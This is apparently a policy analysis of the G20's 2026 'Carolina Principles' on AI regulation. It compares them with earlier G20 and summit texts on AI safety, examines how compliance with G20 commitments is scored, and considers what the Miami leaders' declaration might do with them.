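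A government that already wants lighter rules can use the Principles to justify them. For example, a minister who wants to delay a popular AI law could cite the advice of the whole G20, which sounds better than admitting that companies complained. The Principles would not have changed what the minister wanted, but they might help the minister get the delay.

The effect on investors is probably the weakest. A company choosing where to build a data centre might take a government's endorsement as a hint that it will not add new rules soon. But ministers also called on each member to make its own policies, so an investor would learn more from the country's laws and pending bills.

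| Possible effect | What would be good evidence | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard in trade talks | A written demand or a trade agreement that quotes one of the points | A complaint about foreign AI rules that American officials were already making |
| Template | A later declaration or law that repeats unusual wording, such as "delayed or forgone adoption" | General phrases such as "pro-innovation", which were already in use |
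| Cover for lighter rules | A minister who cites the Principles to win over opponents of a repeal or delay | A repeal or delay that the government had planned before September 2026 |
| Signal to investors | A company that names the Principles as a reason for an investment | A rise in technology shares on a day with other news |

Crediting III.5 for the EU's AI Omnibus would be an example of the mistake in the third row. The EU adopted the Omnibus before the Principles were final, even though it reads like an application of III.5.

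### What happened to earlier texts

The G20 and a separate series of AI summits had produced several non-binding texts on AI before 2026. The table compares the treatment of safety in those texts and in the ones from Chapel Hill.

| Text | Who agreed | Safety | What ministers left out in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | All members | AI systems should be robust, secure and safe | The principle itself, though they acknowledged the 2019 text by name |
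| New Delhi leaders' declaration, 2023 | All members | AI should serve the public while "protecting people's rights and safety" | Human oversight, bias, and a promise to further talks on international governance |
| Maceió declaration of digital ministers, 2024 | All members | Safety is one of the conditions for trustworthy AI | The aim of using AI to reduce inequality |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | The word "safe" |
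| Cape Town ministers' meeting, 2025 | No consensus, because the United States objected; the chair issued a statement | No agreed wording | Nothing, since members had agreed on nothing |

Raina and Batra (2024) note in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus in March 2024. The United States had proposed the resolution. In Chapel Hill, ministers omitted "safe" and wrote of "secure and trustworthy" AI.

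The American position had changed even though Trump was also president in 2019, when the United States accepted the G20 AI Principles, including the one on safety. In AGORA, a database of AI policies, the entry *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* tags that year's text with eight risk factors, including bias, explainability and privacy.

Britain's reasons for not signing the Paris statement differed in part from Vance's objection to heavy regulation. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A government can therefore refuse a text on AI because it wants a stronger one, and Britain's refusal did not mean it shared the American view of safety.

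Much of the Carolina Principles resembles the G20's 2019 text on AI, which had two sections. Members supported the first, on values such as safety and accountability, but only "took note" of the second, which recommended that governments test AI in controlled environments and adapt existing regulation to encourage innovation, among other things. Seven years later, ministers gave similar advice in II.1 and III.5. In effect, they endorsed recommendations that members had previously only noted, and reduced the values members had supported to a mention in the accompanying documents.

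The G20's wording also became weaker. Leaders at the Johannesburg summit, held without the United States, "reaffirmed" the G20 AI Principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. Ministers used "acknowledge" in the G20 statement from Chapel Hill. In diplomatic language, reaffirming a text renews a commitment, while acknowledging it admits little more than that it exists. Leaders had promised in 2023 to promote talks on the international governance of AI, but the 2026 ministers only allowed for them.

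The New Delhi declaration is the best guide to what the Carolina Principles might do. Raina and Batra report that leaders committed in it to a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that would maximise the benefits of AI and take account of its risks. The EU adopted its AI Act nine months later, and South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024. Neither treated the commitment as an obstacle, and both could say that their laws encouraged innovation by building trust. The Carolina Principles give more specific advice, especially in III.2, so ignoring them would be a little more awkward. But they contain enough qualifying phrases for a government to make the same argument.

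G20 wording seems to follow the policies of the largest members more than it shapes them. In 2023, G20 leaders wrote more about AI safety than ministers did in 2026, but the main practical work on safety at the time happened elsewhere. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models around the time of a separate AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. The Carolina Principles omitted safety, but American and European officials still worked on pre-release review.

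### How researchers measure compliance

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep the promises their leaders make at summits. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. It then converts the average score, S, into a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1), so a member that only partly complies with every promise gets 50 percent.

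Very different conduct can produce the same percentage. An average of 70 percent, or +0.40, could mean that 40 percent of the scores were full and the rest partial, or that 70 percent were full and 30 percent were outright failures. A reader who assumes that members kept 70 percent of their promises could be badly wrong.

Raina and Batra assessed whether G20 members had kept their New Delhi promise to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". All 20 members they scored received +1, the highest score, including China, Russia, the United States and the EU, despite their different policies.

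The promise was easy to keep, and the scoring rules made it easier because a spoken affirmation could count as action and members did not need to start anything new. Argentina's record begins with a seminar on web accessibility and AI on 20 September 2023. The seminar took place less than two weeks after the summit, so the organisers had almost certainly planned it beforehand. The record also includes the UN resolution of March 2024, which UN members accepted by consensus. These actions fit the promise, but Argentina would probably have taken them without it.

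A compliance score measures whether a government did what it promised, but it can't establish that the promise caused the action. That would require evidence of what the government would have done otherwise, such as an earlier plan that it changed. Governments also tend to promise what they already intend to do, which produces high scores even if summits have no influence.

The Research Group's next report, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur 2025), assessed a commitment to work with digital platforms on transparency and responsibility. Members' compliance averaged 79 percent, and the EU received full marks. But the transparency duties in the EU's Digital Services Act had applied in full since February 2024, nine months before the summit, so the EU's score may not reflect any change caused by the commitment.

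| Commitments assessed | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| AI governance, New Delhi 2023 | 100% |
| Digital platform transparency, Rio 2024 | 79% |
| All 13 selected commitments, Rio 2024 | 70% |
| United States, same 13 commitments | 27% |
| European Union, same 13 commitments | 92% |

Wu and Kaur's 13 commitments came from 174, and none was about AI. The researchers chose them partly because members could make some progress within a year, so the average may not describe the other 161. It is close, though, to the group's average of 71 percent for the 17 summits from 2008 to 2022, which the Saudi Gazette reported. The Global Solutions Initiative's *G20 performance on the digital economy* gives a lower average, 57 percent, for five early digital commitments that the group assessed from summits up to 2018.

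The American score is the most informative figure in the table. The United States agreed to the Rio commitments in November 2024 under President Biden, two months before Trump took office. For the period to August 2025, the researchers gave the country −1 on eight of the 13 commitments, including those on health, biodiversity and disaster risk. A score this low is good evidence that the promises did not restrain a new administration that disagreed with them, although a high score cannot prove that a promise influenced a government. The next American president, or the next government in any other member, could set aside the Carolina Principles just as easily.

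The Research Group scores commitments from leaders' declarations, so it would normally score the Carolina Principles only if leaders repeated them in Miami. If it did score them, nearly every member could get full marks on III.1, because every member already applies some existing sector rules to AI "where appropriate". A better test would compare members that endorsed the Principles with similar countries that did not. South Africa is the only clear candidate in the G20 for a country that did not endorse them, and one country is too few for a comparison.

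### What governments did after September

Writers quickly put the Principles to political use. Bloomberg's report in The Star called the endorsement a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. Bolt's *President Trump Just Scored a Major AI Win at the G20* (2026), a conservative American commentary published on 7 September, went further, apparently prompted by one of Trump's social media posts. Four days later, the Global Times commentary cited the Principles as evidence of American self-interest. Supporters and critics agreed that the Principles were an American success, but their arguments did not depend on showing that any country had changed its rules.

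Legal uses of the Principles would take longer to appear. Most parliaments need more than three months to draft and pass a law, and trade negotiators often keep their demands confidential. If no government had quoted the Principles in a law or trade demand by early December, that would therefore be weak evidence that none ever will.

After endorsing the principles, the EU continued the inquiry into AI companies that it had begun in August. The accord of 29 September moved the United States towards more oversight within four weeks of the endorsement, for reasons that had little to do with the G20. Because the accord was voluntary, it did not contradict the principles' advice on new regulation.

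While in Shenzhen for the APEC summit in November, 11 weeks after both their governments had endorsed the Carolina Principles, Trump and Xi kept to their earlier positions. Euronews' *Trump lehnt globale KI-Regulierung ab* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI regulation and warned against slowing innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and clear human control. The endorsement had not brought their views on international rules closer, though ministers had not written it for that purpose.

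Some members may have expected all along to wait out the American presidency. Shortly before it began, the Taipei Times (2025) quoted an unnamed delegate as saying that countries could "lay low" for the year and then resume their work. If many governments think this way, the real test of the Principles will come under Britain, which takes over next. Global Governance Media's pre-summit magazine, *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), lists an article by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI, climate and the 2027 agenda. Britain could build on the Principles, add safety to them or stop mentioning them, as usually happens with a text that only one presidency cared about.

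### The leaders' declaration on 6 December

As of 6 December, only ministers had endorsed the Principles, because the leaders had not yet met. The sherpas had been working on a draft declaration since at least their third meeting, in Washington at the start of October. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in a 3 October headline that everything was going to plan. But negotiators still disagreed about trade in early December, and the sherpas had one more meeting before the summit.

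Geopolitical disputes were probably a greater threat to an agreement than AI. The foreign ministers failed to produce a communiqué in Atlanta on 31 October because they disagreed about Ukraine and the conflict between the United States and Iran, according to 王's *G20-Außenministertreffen endet ohne gemeinsames Kommuniqué* (2026), a report from Chinese state radio. Rubio said afterwards that the participants recognised the importance of subjects such as shipping routes, critical minerals and food security but remained divided on solutions. News.at's *G20-Finanzminister beenden Gipfel mit gemeinsamer Erklärung* (2026) reports that China had also objected to a passage on freedom of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz at the finance ministers' meeting. A dispute of this kind could prevent the leaders from formally adopting the Principles even if every government still supported them.

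The American hosts had a reason to protect the Carolina Principles. Chatham House's *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025) predicted that the White House would be under pressure to show leadership if it wanted to present successes. The Chapel Hill texts were among the few from that year on which ministers had recorded no dissent, so they were an obvious choice for the declaration. But in July, sources had complained that Washington was emptying the summit of content, according to The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026). The full title of Brozus's *Finale in Miami* (2026), a study published on 4 December by the German research institute SWP, describes the American presidency as "disruptive".

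If leaders mention the Principles, their choice of verb will matter. "Endorse" or "adopt" would make the text the leaders' own, "welcome" would give it the same treatment the AI Principles received in Osaka, and "take note of" would commit them to almost nothing. They could also attach the full text or summarize it in a sentence, which might omit "where appropriate" or, as the Ministerial Statement did, "adequately".

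If the leaders cannot agree on a declaration, the United States can publish a chair's statement that includes the Principles. The ministers' endorsement would still stand, but later presidencies could more easily treat the Principles as an American text.
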